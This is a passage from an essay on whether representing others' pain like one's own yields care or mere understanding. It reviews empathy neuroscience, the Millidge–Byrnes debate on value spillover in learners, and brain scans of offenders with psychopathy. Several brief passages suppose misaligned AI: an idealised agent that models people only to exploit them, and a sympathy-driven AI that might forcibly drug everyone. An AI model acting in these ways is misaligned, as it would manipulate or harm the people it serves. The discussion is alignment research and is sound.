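# Whether representing others like oneself produces care or only understanding

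## What shared representation, understanding and care mean

The word "empathy" is used loosely for several ways in which one mind registers the state of another. Edward Titchener brought it into English over a hundred years ago to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into", and theorists still disagree about its exact meaning (Lockwood, *The anatomy of empathy*, 2016). Zaki and colleagues (2016) define empathy as the ability and tendency to share and understand other people's internal states. Sharing is fairly literal here, because some of the brain regions that are active when people are in pain are also active when they see someone else in pain. Engineers have begun to build a similar overlap into artificial systems. Researchers call this overlap shared representation, or self-other overlap.

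The dispute is over whether shared representation explains care or only understanding. In the chapter *These Things Called Empathy*, the psychologist Daniel Batson separates two questions that researchers have used empathy to answer: how one person can know what another is thinking and feeling, and what leads one person to respond with care to another's suffering. Shared representation is a plausible answer to the first question. Many people think it also answers the second, but that is much less obvious, because knowing how others feel is as useful for manipulating them as for helping them.

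Suppose a woman sees a heavy door close on a stranger's hand. Something in her brain now represents his state, meaning that it stands for the fact that he is in pain and varies with how bad the pain looks. She also predicts that he will shout and pull at the door. Her stomach tightens and her own fingers curl, so she is feeling something herself. She runs over and pushes the door open, although she is late for a train.

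All of this takes about a second and feels like one event, but we can easily imagine the parts occurring separately. Someone who had slammed the door on purpose would need the representation and the prediction to know that it had hurt the other person. A squeamish passer-by might feel the jolt in the stomach and hurry away. An experienced paramedic might free the hand without feeling much.

### Measuring understanding, feeling and care

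Cognitive empathy means working out what another person thinks or feels, whether or not one feels anything oneself. Researchers test it with recognition tasks such as Reading the Mind in the Eyes, one of the best known, in which participants look at a photograph of a pair of eyes and pick the word that best fits the person's state of mind. Questionnaires instead ask people to rate their own ability, with items such as "I can easily tell if someone else wants to enter a conversation," from the Questionnaire of Cognitive and Affective Empathy. Someone who reads others well but despises them could do well on both kinds of measure.

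Affect sharing, also called affective empathy, means having a feeling because someone else has a similar one. Lockwood adds that the observer must know where the feeling came from. Without that knowledge, it is called emotional contagion, as when one baby's crying sets off another's. Affect sharing is hard to measure. The Interpersonal Reactivity Index, probably the most influential empathy questionnaire, has scales for perspective taking, fantasy, concern for others and personal distress, but Lockwood notes that none of them measures vicarious experience itself. The meaning of a reported correlation with "empathy scores" therefore depends on which scale the researchers used. Dressel, Nero and colleagues (2026), in *Lonelier people feel less empathic despite intact neural empathy responses*, used a more direct measure. They asked participants to rate their own pain and a partner's pain under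 similar stimulation, and counted a smaller gap between the ratings as more empathy. But a participant who felt nothing for the partner and assumed that the same pressure hurts everyone equally would get a perfect score.

Care is a motive to improve another's state for the other's sake. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) frames the issue as whether people can hold another person's welfare as an ultimate goal or always ultimately seek some benefit to themselves. The sceptical answer is old and hard to refute, since a person who helps may do so only to relieve their own distress. Decety (2025), in *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making*, notes that a distressed observer can get relief by helping or by leaving, and that psychologists still argue over how to tell an egoistic motive from an altruistic one. Some evidence suggests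 that distress and concern differ. In an interview with the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, the neuroscientist Tania Singer says that empathy recruits negative emotions while compassion brings positive feelings. According to Scientific American's *The Good and Bad of Empathy*, Batson found that people who feel compassion help more often than people who are upset by another's distress.

We can't observe motives directly, so the best available measure of care is whether people will take on a burden to help someone when they have nothing to gain. In *Avoiding Pain to Others Motivates Effortful Prosocial Behavior*, Massaccesi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 50 people a device to squeeze. On each trial, participants could rest, which meant six electric shocks, or squeeze at 40 to 80 percent of their full strength to reduce the number to between one and five. The shocks were for the participant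 on half the trials and for a stranger they would never meet on the other half. (The stranger was an actor and received no shocks.) People chose to squeeze on 71 percent of the trials for the stranger and 67 percent of the trials for themselves, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Participants' willingness to work for the stranger had practically no correlation with their questionnaire scores for cognitive empathy (0.01) or affective empathy (−0.07). With 50 people, the experiment could have missed a modest link, but the result still casts doubt on using empathy questionnaires to measure care. Choosing to make the effort isn't a perfect measure either, because a participant who squeezed to avoid feeling guilty would look the same as one who squeezed for the stranger's sake.

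### Overlap on a brain scan

The leading theory of how sharing works is Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal's perception-action model. *Empathy* (Preston and de Waal, 2002) proposes that perceiving another's state activates the observer's own representations of that state, which then trigger bodily responses. On this account, the woman's fingers curl because seeing a crushed hand activates some of the same representations that having her own hand crushed would. Preston and de Waal write that the mechanism helps mothers and infants bond, and that it also helps animals model competitors and predators. Their position is more cautious than the idea that humans are built to be kind, which the model is often cited to support. De Waal later wrote, as quoted in Scientific American, that there is "no obligatory connection between empathy and kindness".

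Two years after the model appeared, *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (Singer et al., 2004) provided what became the standard evidence for it. Singer and colleagues scanned 16 women, each with her male partner sitting next to the scanner. An electrode gave painful shocks to one or the other, and a signal told the woman when her partner was receiving one. The anterior insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, responded both to her own pain and to the signal that he was in pain. So did the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, though many later papers place this overlap slightly further back, in the midcingulate cortex. The areas that register where a pain is and what it feels like on the skin responded only to her own shocks. Singer and colleagues concluded that people share the emotional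 side of another's pain but not the sensory side.

Women with higher empathy scores showed stronger responses in the shared areas. This is the closest the study comes to showing care, but it is weak evidence because the scores came from questionnaires, the person in pain was a loved one, and nobody had a chance to help.

### Overlap of activation and overlap of code

This kind of scanner measures blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, each a few millimetres across and containing a huge number of neurons. If a region responds both to one's own pain and to another's, there are at least two explanations. The same neurons may be doing the same thing in both cases, which would be a shared code. Or the same voxels may contain two separate populations of neurons, one for each case, whose signals the scanner combines. Zaki and colleagues (2007) warned that the brain may process one's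 own pain and another's differently despite the overlap.

In a database of more than 3,500 imaging studies, the anterior insula and the neighbouring cingulate cortex were also among the areas most often active, whatever the task. Overlap there could therefore reflect attention, arousal or a general sense that something bad is happening.

To test whether two states share a code, researchers look at the fine pattern of activity across many voxels. They train a program to distinguish strong from weak pain in scans of people in pain, then test it on scans of people watching others in pain. If it still works, the two states have more in common than their location in the brain. Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, ran this test on 28 people, who felt heat on an arm or foot and also looked at pictures of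 injured hands and feet while imagining the injuries as their own. A pattern established for felt pain in earlier studies distinguished strong from weak heat in every participant but did no better than chance on the pictures. A new pattern for observed pain sorted the pictures perfectly but performed at chance on the heat. Even where the two kinds of activation overlapped in the insula and cingulate, neither pattern could predict the other kind of pain. Observed pain relied mostly on regions people use to think about other minds.

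Other groups, and later one of the same researchers, got different results. Without those results, the evidence would suggest little sharing.

Corradi-Dell'Acqua, Tusche and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-modal representations of first-hand and vicarious pain, disgust and fairness*, gave 19 women painful shocks, foul-tasting liquids and unfair offers of money, and had them watch a friend receive the same. In the left insula and midcingulate cortex, a program trained on brain activity during a woman's own pain could detect both her friend's pain and her friend's disgust. The pattern shared between self and other therefore seems to represent unpleasantness in general rather than pain specifically. In the right insula, patterns were distinct for each person and type of event. The effects and the sample were small.

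Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues*, found a brain pattern more specific to pain. They trained a program on brain scans of 238 people looking at pictures of injured limbs and pained faces, then applied it to separate scans of people feeling heat. It told high heat from low heat 94 percent of the time, but was poor at telling upsetting but painless pictures from neutral ones. Tor Wager co-wrote both this paper and the one by Krishnan and colleagues, so rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain the conflict. Participants in the earlier study rated the pain they saw, while those in the later one just looked. The earlier program was also trained to grade the intensity of observed pain, and the later one to tell painful pictures from harmless ones. The brain may use the same signal for feeling pain and for registering that somebody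 else is hurt, and judge how badly they are hurt by other means, though nobody has shown this.

People may also differ. As many as a quarter say they feel actual pain when they see someone else in pain, for example in their own finger when another person traps one. Li, Racey and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, scanned 65 volunteers and found that the patterns for their own pain and another person's were harder to tell apart in these people. They also found some transfer between the two kinds of pain across the whole group, but this result calls for caution because the program trained on the other person's pain could not recognise that pain in fresh scans, even though it recognised the participant's own.

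The clearest evidence for a shared code comes from rats, in which researchers can record from single cells. Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, found neurons that fire both when a rat is in pain and when it watches another rat receive shocks. A decoder trained only on neural activity recorded while the rat watched could decode the intensity of the rat's own pain.

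It seems likely that a shared code exists, that it is partial, and that much of it concerns unpleasantness in general. The newest of these studies gives a reason to doubt that this code has anything to do with care. Dressel and colleagues scanned 54 people and found similar patterns for felt and observed pain in both the insula and the cingulate. People whose patterns in the left insula were more alike also gave more similar ratings to their own and their partner's pain, as one would expect if the patterns reflect sharing. But in the cingulate, people with more similar patterns reported less concern for others. The cluster was tiny and the study measured concern by questionnaire, so this is weak evidence that more sharing goes with less caring, and somewhat better evidence that the two are different things.

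### Reward and value

The scans don't show what the observer's brain does with a shared state. Two terms from the study of learning, reward and value function, help describe this. Reward is the signal that teaches a learning system what to seek and what to avoid, and pain acts as negative reward. A value function is a learned estimate of the reward that a situation will lead to. A child who has once trapped a finger in a door pulls their hand away before it hurts the next time, because the sight of the door closing already looks bad.

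A system can represent a situation in full detail and assign it no value at all. The squeezing experiment makes this concrete. Massaccesi and colleagues found that a simple formula described the choices well:

value of squeezing = −(shocks remaining) − κ × (effort level)²

Effort runs from 1 to 5, resting always has a value of −6, and κ (kappa) measures how much a person minds the effort. The average κ was 0.17 when the shocks were for the stranger. With one shock remaining, the hardest squeeze has a value of −1 − 0.17 × 25, or −5.25. This is higher than −6, so a typical participant would probably squeeze. With three shocks remaining, the value is −7.25, so the participant would probably rest. When people worked for themselves, the average κ was almost the same, at 0.19.

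The minus sign in front of the stranger's shocks means that the stranger's pain counts as bad for the participant. If a participant knew exactly how many shocks the stranger would get and didn't mind, the same number would be multiplied by zero, and for a sadist the sign would be plus. The formula describes how people act once another's pain counts as bad for them, but it does not explain why it does.

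### Three hypotheses

One view is that shared representation is enough to produce care, because the negative value of pain is shared too. The introduction to *Endogenous opioid receptor system mediates costly altruism in the human brain*, a 2024 study of costly helping, gives a short version of this argument: if seeing another's pain activates our own, then the mechanisms that evolved to protect us from damage will also move us to protect the other person. In learning terms, the value that a person has attached to their own pain spreads to anything they represent in the same way.

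The opposite view is that shared representation produces only prediction. A brain that already has machinery for pain can reuse it to predict what a person in pain will do. That prediction is useful whether one wants to help the person or harm them, so on this view care must have another source. Decety, for example, traces concern for others to a caring motivation that is a biological adaptation in its own right.

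An intermediate view is that sharing is one ingredient of care, and its effect depends on how the observer values the shared state. The same jolt in the stomach could lead one person to help and another to walk away, and a third might enjoy it. Decety's account fits best here, because it holds that affect sharing can lead to either helping or withdrawal.

These views disagree about which dissociations should turn up, meaning cases where one capacity is impaired or changed and another is spared.

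| Case | Sharing suffices | Sharing only predicts | Sharing is an ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone shares another's pain and doesn't care | Should not happen | Should be common | Happens when the observer values the shared state differently |
| Someone cares without sharing | Possible, if care has other sources too | Should be common | Possible, but one usual support for care is missing |
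| An experiment weakens sharing in a caring person | Less helping | Poorer prediction, equal willingness to help | Less helping |
| An experiment changes how a person values the shared state and leaves the sharing alone | Should be impossible, because the value comes with the sharing | No effect on helping | More helping, less helping or even harm |

A single solid case of sharing without care would refute the claim that sharing suffices, but it wouldn't decide between the other two views. The clearest way to separate those two is to experimentally change either the sharing or the value a person puts on the shared state, then measure helping. Some much-discussed cases are less informative than they look. For example, if people with psychopathy shared less of others' pain and cared less about it, that would fit the view that sharing suffices and the ingredient view equally well.

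If someone registers another's pain and doesn't care, a defender of the view that sharing another's pain is enough to produce care can always reply that the sharing must have been incomplete. This reply has some plausibility, because the shared code looks partial even in ordinary people. But it needs a measure of sharing that doesn't depend on whether the person went on to help, since otherwise no case could count against the view.

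## The argument over whether value learned for oneself spreads to others

If sharing another's pain is enough to produce care, something must make the badness that people attach to their own pain also attach to a stranger's. Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, proposes an explanation. Millidge, an AI researcher, calls the essay "pretty speculative", and the debate over it has taken place mostly in blog posts and comments. But the debate bears directly on the question, because its main critic, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, accepts much of Millidge's picture of how brains learn and disagrees about what happens after the first few learning experiences.

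### How value could spread

The argument starts with the cortex, which builds a world model that predicts sensory input and can distinguish an enormous number of situations. Reward is much simpler, perhaps close to a single number. Nobody lives long enough to learn the reward of every situation by experience, so the brain has to estimate the reward of new situations from those it has already met. It has to do the same when planning, because it is comparing imagined outcomes. Millidge calls the part of the brain that makes these estimates a learned reward model. A commenter on the essay pointed out that "value function" is a better name, because predicting reward doesn't necessarily motivate action.

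A good world model also compresses what it stores. If it treated "my hand is trapped" and "his hand is trapped" as unrelated events, it would have to learn everything about trapped hands twice. Millidge estimates that keeping self and other completely separate would take at least twice the storage and twice the data. It is more efficient to have one concept of a trapped hand and add whose hand it is, which makes the internal representations of the two events similar. On this view, mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal does something and when it sees another do it, are no more surprising than neurons that respond to a cup wherever it stands.

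The value function gives similar values to similar codes. So if a person's own trapped hand has a strongly negative value, someone else's trapped hand will also get a somewhat negative value, even though the underlying reward is entirely selfish. Millidge calls this proto-empathy. It is a mistake by the measure of the selfish reward, because the other person's injury doesn't hurt the observer.

Millidge acknowledges that the theory resembles Preston and de Waal's perception-action model. The new claim is that any animal or machine that learns values on top of a general world model should have some empathy, so natural selection did not need to build it for its social benefits. On this account, evolution then strengthens empathy in some settings, such as parenting, and weakens it in others, such as rivalry.

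The theory predicts more empathy for those who resemble us, and people do feel more empathy for species closely related to humans. This is weak support, because theories that kindness evolved to benefit kin and allies predict much the same thing. Millidge also suggests that more powerful models might have wider empathy, but adds that they might draw finer distinctions between self and other, which would narrow it.

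### Understanding without a motive

Millidge doesn't think that understanding other minds makes an agent want to help them. Any system that gets good enough at predicting its surroundings will model the people in them, because people's beliefs and desires predict their actions well. The essay's example of pure understanding is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that plans perfectly towards a goal. AIXI would simulate a person's mind in great detail and use the simulation only to exploit them. Their distress wouldn't move it, because it can look up the exact value of any situation and so has no learned value function that could make a mistake.

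On Millidge's account, care comes from an approximation, and an agent that knew exactly which situations led to reward would have none. Better learning should therefore reduce care unless something else sustains it.

The account also separates feeling from motive. Millidge attributes the motive to help to the value function, which in the brain depends on dopamine. The jolt in the stomach comes from another predictor, centred on the amygdala, that learns which situations come before pain, flinching or flight. When this predictor receives the code for someone else's pain, it wrongly predicts pain for the observer and triggers a flinch. Affect sharing and care would then be similar mistakes in different systems, and damage to one system might leave the other intact.

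Millidge explains psychopathy as a fault in this mechanism. He argues that people with psychopathy don't only lack empathy, as is popularly believed, but also tend to have blunted emotions, poor self-control and trouble learning from punishment. If they attach value poorly to their own situations, they have little to spread to anyone else's. If this explanation is right, callous people should also learn poorly from their own rewards and punishments, which can be tested without the brain scans of offenders discussed in the next section. Finding a group of callous people who learn normally would be evidence against it.

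### Tofu and feta

Byrnes (2024), in *Against empathy-by-default*, thinks the argument fails at its last step. Tofu and feta are both food, look alike and can go on a fork, so their codes in the brain must overlap. But liking tofu doesn't make people keep liking feta once they have tasted it, because the two taste different and adults form a separate opinion of each.

The same goes for "me eating tofu" and "Ahmed eating tofu". I taste the tofu, need to chew and end up full only if I'm the one eating it. A world model that couldn't tell these cases apart would make bad predictions, so their codes must differ enough to keep them separate. The value function can then learn to treat them differently, as it did with tofu and feta.

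Byrnes grants that some value spreads at first. A child who loves tofu may feel good about the first block of feta they see, and a baby who likes hugs may briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. But seeing that hug brings the baby no reward, so learning corrects the value function. The overlap in meaning remains, because "hug" is still the right concept for both events.

### A learner with two features

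A very small learner shows how this works. Suppose it describes each event by two features, "eating" and "self", which are either 1 or 0, and estimates value like this:

value = (weight on eating × eating) + (weight on self × self)

Both weights start at zero. After every event, the learner compares its estimate with the actual reward and adds a tenth of the error to the weight of each feature that was present. At first, it experiences only its own meals, each with a reward of 10. At the first meal, the estimate is 0 and the error is 10, so both weights rise to 1. At the second, the estimate is 2 and the error is 8, so both rise to 1.8. They level off at 5 each, which gives the correct estimate of 10.

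When someone else eats, "eating" is 1 and "self" is 0, so the learner values the other's meal at 5. This is a simple example of Millidge's spillover. The learner's experience didn't favour this result, since weights of 10 and 0, or 0 and 10, would have predicted its own meals just as well. It split the credit evenly because both weights started at zero and the features always appeared together.

But the other's meal brings no reward. The estimate was 5 too high, so the weight on eating drops to 4.5. At the learner's next meal the estimate is 9.5, slightly too low, and both weights rise by 0.05. As the two kinds of event alternate, the weight on eating approaches 0 and the other weight approaches 10, the only pair that fits both. The learner still has a feature that is active whoever is eating, and could use it to predict that the plate will soon be empty, but that feature no longer carries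 any value.

With these final weights, the learner would value itself at 10 even when it wasn't eating, which makes no sense. If we add idle moments with a reward of 0, no pair of weights fits everything. When all three kinds of event are equally common, the best compromise is about 3.3 for each weight, so a learner this crude will always place some value on other people's meals. Adding a third feature that is active only when the learner itself is eating fixes this. That feature ends up with a weight of 10 and the others with 0. Byrnes's argument therefore depends on the brain being able to represent such combinations, and it clearly can, since people rarely lose track of who is eating.

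### If learning stops early

Suppose instead that someone freezes the weights at 5 and 5 before the learner has seen anyone else eat. It will value other people's meals at 5 for as long as it runs. It would give up anything worth less than 5 to let someone else eat, and would never learn that it got nothing in return. Judged by its behaviour, the learner would count as caring.

The case matters because many AI systems, including most language models, learn during training and then run with fixed weights. Byrnes's argument is about learners that never stop. In *Social drives 1* (2025) he says explicitly that human desires keep updating in response to reward, even in adulthood. For a frozen system, what matters is whether its training included enough cases in which its own reward and another's parted ways. If it did, the spillover may have gone before the freeze. (Researchers have also tried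 to create overlap in language models directly, which a later section describes.)

Freezing is an unreliable basis for care, though. The learner's even split came from its starting point, and one that began with weights of −4 and 4 would have ended at 1 and 9, with very little concern for anyone else. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes this kind of dependence on history as a general drawback of stopping early. Another drawback is that nobody knows how a concept learned in familiar situations will extend to unfamiliar ones. If learning stops too late, the system will have discovered and exploited the errors in its reward. Byrnes thinks that stopping all such learning at a fixed time is too crude to work.

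Even a learner that keeps updating can act once on value that has spilled over to others. *Reward Function Design* (2025), another of Byrnes's essays, explains that a planner judges a plan by its learned values and gets the actual reward only afterwards. That is how people can refuse an addictive drug that they would enjoy. Byrnes worries about AI systems whose first bad plan does irreversible harm. By the same logic, misplaced value could lead to one generous act before it is corrected, but it couldn't explain a lifetime of generosity.

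### Why people still flinch

Adults react to other people's pain. Byrnes says he still cringes when he sees someone take an unexpected punch in the stomach. If spillover disappears so quickly, it is unclear why this reaction persists.

He answers that a needless flinch does almost no harm. If a movement in the corner of the eye has a 2 percent chance of coming before a blow, it makes sense to tense up every time and accept about fifty false alarms for each useful one. A sensible learning process would therefore barely react to the false alarms. Byrnes thinks decisions are different, because he guesses that the brain devotes something like 10,000 times as many neurons to judging whether a thought is good or bad as to judging whether to cringe. It should therefore have no trouble learning that another's pain is harmless to oneself. A commenter on Millidge's essay made a related point about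 rats that will not pull a lever for food if it shocks another rat. Losing food should be enough to make them unlearn the refusal, even if a needless flinch does too little harm to be unlearned.

This is persuasive for costly help, but it leaves room for spillover to survive wherever acting on it is almost free.

Jan Kulveit defends Millidge's conclusion differently in the comment *I expected quite different argument for empathy*, suggesting that the most efficient way to predict people is to run their situation through one's own brain, which then produces similar feelings. Byrnes agrees that people do this, but not that it gives them a motive to care, because people keep track of why something is good or bad. Someone who enjoys the feel of a fork sliding into tofu has good reason to expect the same from feta, but someone who picks up tofu only because it tastes good has learned nothing about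 whether to pick up feta. Similarly, being punched in the stomach is bad because it hurts. A callous person who sees Ahmed get punched might be reminded of that, notice that nothing hurts, and carry on with their day.

Another commenter described coming from behind to win a strategy game. They vividly imagined the opponent's dismay, and it made them chuckle. When they were beating someone who was trying hard but outmatched, they felt sorry for that person instead. In both cases they reacted to the simulated feeling rather than sharing it, and they doubted that a more accurate simulation would change that.

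### What Millidge concedes

Byrnes had first raised the objection in 2023, in the comments under Millidge's essay, using chocolate instead of tofu. Millidge replied that some empathy does get trained away, since people become desensitised to things they see often and many lose empathy with age and experience. Millidge suggested that where empathy lasts, the brain may check whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then supply a real reward or punishment, which would produce shared happiness or schadenfreude.

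That reply concedes a good deal, because if lasting concern needs an extra mechanism that makes a friend's happiness rewarding, then overlap alone doesn't produce it. The essay had already moved partway toward this view. It cites a study of Jewish Israeli and Arab Palestinian adolescents whose brains at first responded to people from both groups, but then responded less to the other side and more to their own. Millidge concludes that the cortex must learn to edit the values that overlap produces.

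A commenter expected strong optimisation to eliminate the effect, and Millidge answered that it probably would. This leaves a weaker thesis, that overlap offers a "natural hook" for care, which designers of AI systems could strengthen with suitable training. Someone in the later thread put it well by saying that learned values give a mind the potential for empathy. Byrnes can accept most of that. He thinks the overlap in meaning is plausibly an ingredient in the mechanisms that evolved to make people care.

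The same commenter suggested that the right surroundings might be enough without any special mechanism. A small child depends on its parents, so their well-being predicts its own. Byrnes replied that he wasn't allowed to drive as a child, but started without hesitation once he was old enough. Similarly, a value that depends on a benefit should disappear when the benefit does. The commenter answered that kindness remains beneficial in almost every setting. That may be true, but it describes people who are kind because it benefits them, and Byrnes would expect such people to turn on their friends when circumstances change.

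### Sympathy Reward

If learning removes any value that reward doesn't support, lasting sympathy needs its own reward. Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) proposes a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem that provides one. He later named part of its output Sympathy Reward, which is real reward when a friend seems happy and real punishment when a friend seems to suffer.

The circuit has to respond to thoughts as well as sights, since people also worry about friends who are far away. Byrnes uses a spider to explain how it could. Genes can build a crude detector for a big spider in plain view and attach punishment to it, but they can't build one for a spider hidden behind the sofa. If only the value function generalised from the visible spider to the hidden one, no punishment would follow from the hidden spider. People would soon learn to ignore it, and could make themselves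 feel better about a visible one by closing their eyes. Byrnes therefore puts some of the generalisation before the reward signal. A separate predictor learns which thoughts go with spiders and triggers real punishment, so the value function has nothing to unlearn.

Sympathy starts with inborn detectors for faces, voices, ways of walking and so on. They switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of one's own species). The flag briefly draws attention away from one's own bodily state. The parts of the cortex that model feelings then represent whatever feelings fit the current thought, which is about the other person. As a result, a predictor that has learned to recognise one's own displeasure now responds to the other person's. The predictor learns only while people are attending to their own bodies, so responding to someone else's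 displeasure doesn't train it to stop.

What happens next depends on how the observer regards the other person. Roughly:

sympathy signal = friend-or-enemy setting × importance × how the other seems to feel

The setting is positive for friends and negative for enemies, so an enemy's suffering feels good. Importance depends on a quick burst of arousal, which is why a boss's mood usually matters more than an equally liked neighbour's. Byrnes isn't sure how the brain calculates the setting, but suspects that people who bring good things come to count as friends.

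In the two-feature example, such a signal changes what the learner gets when others eat:

| What the learner experiences | Weight on eating | Weight on self | Value of another's meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own meals, reward 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Its own meals, and others' meals with reward 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Its own meals, and friends' meals with reward 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Its own meals, and enemies' meals with reward −3 | −3 | 13 | −3 |

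The shared feature is the same in every row, and its value depends on the reward. This fits the view that sharing is one ingredient of care. But the weights don't show where the reward came from. A learner that got 3 because well-fed friends tend to share their food would look exactly like one that got 3 from Sympathy Reward. Telling them apart would require removing the benefit of shared food and seeing whether the concern survived.

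Byrnes also offers an explanation for why people care about beings far removed from anyone they have met. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he imagines being offered a bubble tea for his spouse in exchange for destroying a distant planet of peaceful aliens. Nobody would ever know, and the aliens may have no faces or voices that an inborn detector could recognise. He would refuse, and so would most people. He proposes that people learn whom to sympathise with when others are physically present, and that this learning pauses when nobody is there. Thinking about absent people therefore doesn't teach someone to stop caring about them, even over a lifetime. This is also a kind of freezing, but it happens only in situations where learning would do damage.

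The argument that spillover fades is much better supported than the account of what replaces it. Byrnes says that his confidence falls as the proposal goes on and that the circuit itself is speculative. He can only guess where the conspecific flag is in the brain. He cites an experiment in which rats freed trapped rats only when they were friendly towards them, but notes that a simple inborn liking for happy squeaks might explain this just as well. When a reader suggested some psychological experiments, he replied that he could explain the results whichever way they came out, which is a real weakness in a theory with so many adjustable parts.

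### Looking away

Sympathy Reward doesn't always lead to help. Suppose a friend's pain leaves an onlooker at −3 if they do nothing and −2 if they help. If the onlooker can put the friend out of their mind, they return to 0, which is better than either. Byrnes accepts that Sympathy Reward has this consequence.

The simplest way to avoid feeling sympathy for someone is to look away. People can also look at someone without seeing them as a person, come to see them as an enemy, treat them as unimportant, or persuade themselves that the person is fine. Byrnes thinks all of these happen, and that people sometimes dehumanise others to avoid feeling sympathy. A slave owner who felt sympathy would have had a reason to see slaves as less human.

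Byrnes tries to explain why people ever keep looking at someone who is suffering. He suggests that they enjoy being compassionate because others admire it, which he calls Approval Reward and attributes to the same circuit. Anxiety can also hold their attention against their will, and love and the wish for company can keep them close to people who are suffering. If he is right, the squeamish passer-by who hurries away from the trapped hand may have as much Sympathy Reward as the woman who opens the door, and much of what looks like care depends on motives other than sympathy.

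Sympathy that does lead to action can still go wrong. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers building Sympathy Reward into an AI. The AI might extend its sympathy too narrowly and ignore humans, or too broadly and spend its resources on the welfare of teddy bears. The reward also depends only on how others feel, so a powerful AI with nothing else to guide it might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Byrnes thinks people avoid such conclusions largely because Approval Reward makes them respect what others want, but he finds the effects of Approval Reward in an AI even harder to predict than those of Sympathy Reward.

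### Learned matching

Millidge and Byrnes both assume that people can match another's feelings to their own. Psychologists disagree about where that ability comes from. Cecilia Heyes (2018), in *Empathy is not in our genes*, argues that people learn it by association, as a dog learns to salivate at a bell. The sight or sound of an emotion becomes linked to the feeling because the two have often occurred together.

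A crying baby hears its own crying while it feels distress, so it can learn to link the two without help. Babies can't see their own faces, so they rely on adults who copy them to learn which expressions go with which feelings. In studies of Western infants that Heyes cites, babies spent about 65 percent of their waking hours face to face with caregivers. Matching expressions occurred about once a minute, and in 79 percent of cases the adult was copying the baby. Later, people often react to the same event together, as football fans do when their team misses a chance.

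Newborns cry when they hear other newborns cry, and many researchers take this as evidence of inborn empathy. Heyes points out that they cry less at the cries of older babies, and that in one study they cried most at recordings of themselves. This pattern fits learning from their own crying better than it fits an instinct for responding to others. Another study found the reverse, but it played each baby its own cry from 30 seconds earlier, so the sound may have been less novel. The evidence from rodents is simpler. They freeze at the sight of another animal getting a shock only if they have had shocks themselves.

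This kind of learning gives spillover a better chance of lasting than the two-feature example does. If the people around us usually suffer when we do, their distress predicts ours, and a good learner should keep the link. But the link serves as a warning. A rat that freezes when another rat gets a shock is preparing for its own shock, and the association gives it no reason to help. In Heyes's account, whether a person helps depends on a slower, more deliberate process that weighs the automatic feeling against the situation and the relationship. This process may lead the person to comfort the other or to make things worse.

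People can also unlearn what they have learned by association. Heyes describes a 1982 experiment by Englis and colleagues in which people saw someone in distress and then experienced something pleasant themselves. After just 16 rounds, their faces and bodily reactions showed either indifference or what the experimenters called "envious" and "sadistic" responses. This is much as Byrnes's argument about learning would predict, since such experiences teach the learner to give another's state zero or negative weight.

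But the result is a problem for his account of what protects sympathy, since 16 rounds seem to have overcome that protection. His theory offers a possible answer, because it includes one predictor for how another person seems to feel and another for what that person's presence means for oneself. The training may have changed only what the other's distress meant for the participants, and not how they read it. Englis and colleagues measured expressions, bodily reactions and reported feelings, which can't show whether this is what happened or whether the participants would have become less willing to help.

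## Offenders with psychopathy in the brain scanner

Many people with psychopathy hurt others without seeming to mind, so they are an obvious test case for the claim that sharing another's pain is enough to produce care. If the claim is right, they should share very little of other people's pain.

Researchers usually identify psychopathy with the PCL-R. A trained assessor interviews the person, reads their file and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 40. In the United States, a score of 30 or more counts as psychopathy, while European researchers often use 25. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* (Chang, Tillem and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 1 percent of the general population and 15 to 25 percent of prisoners meet the diagnosis. The items fall into two groups, with Factor 1 covering superficial charm, deceit, shallow emotion, callousness and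 lack of remorse, and Factor 2 covering impulsive, irresponsible and antisocial behaviour. Someone can score much higher on one factor than on the other, which complicates almost every result below.

### Watching one hand slap another

High-security institutions rarely have research scanners, and most justice systems won't pay to transport dangerous prisoners to one. According to Medical Xpress' *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* (2013), the Dutch authorities agreed to do so, and Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned 18 offenders with psychopathy and a control group in Groningen.

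Participants first watched short films in which one hand touched another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. The researchers asked them to watch as they would watch a favourite film. They then showed the participants the same films again and asked them to try to feel what one of the people was feeling. Finally, a researcher touched the participants' own hands in similar ways, including slapping them, to find out which brain regions responded to the real experience.

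During the first viewing, the offenders showed less activity than the controls in regions that handle one's own movements, touch and emotions. When the researchers asked them to empathise, the difference almost disappeared. Meffert and colleagues concluded that people with psychopathy may be able to empathise but tend to do so less.

Under instruction, the difference between offenders and controls almost disappeared, but not entirely, and with only 18 offenders the study could easily have missed a moderate difference that remained. The title of Meffert's paper calls the offenders' deliberate responses only "relatively normal", whereas Chang and colleagues describe them simply as similar to those of controls. The instructed viewing also always came second. If the films had become familiar and the controls were reacting less by then, the gap would have narrowed even without any change in the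 offenders. Meffert and colleagues also measured only how strongly each region responded, which can't show whether the offenders represented a slap and the sight of a slap in the same way.

### Imagining one's own pain and someone else's

In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned a much larger sample, 121 men in a medium-security North American prison. On the PCL-R, 37 of them scored high (30 or above), 44 in the middle and 40 low (20 or below). Comparing prisoners with other prisoners avoids confusing psychopathy with the effects of prison life, and the researchers also matched the groups on age, IQ and past drug abuse.

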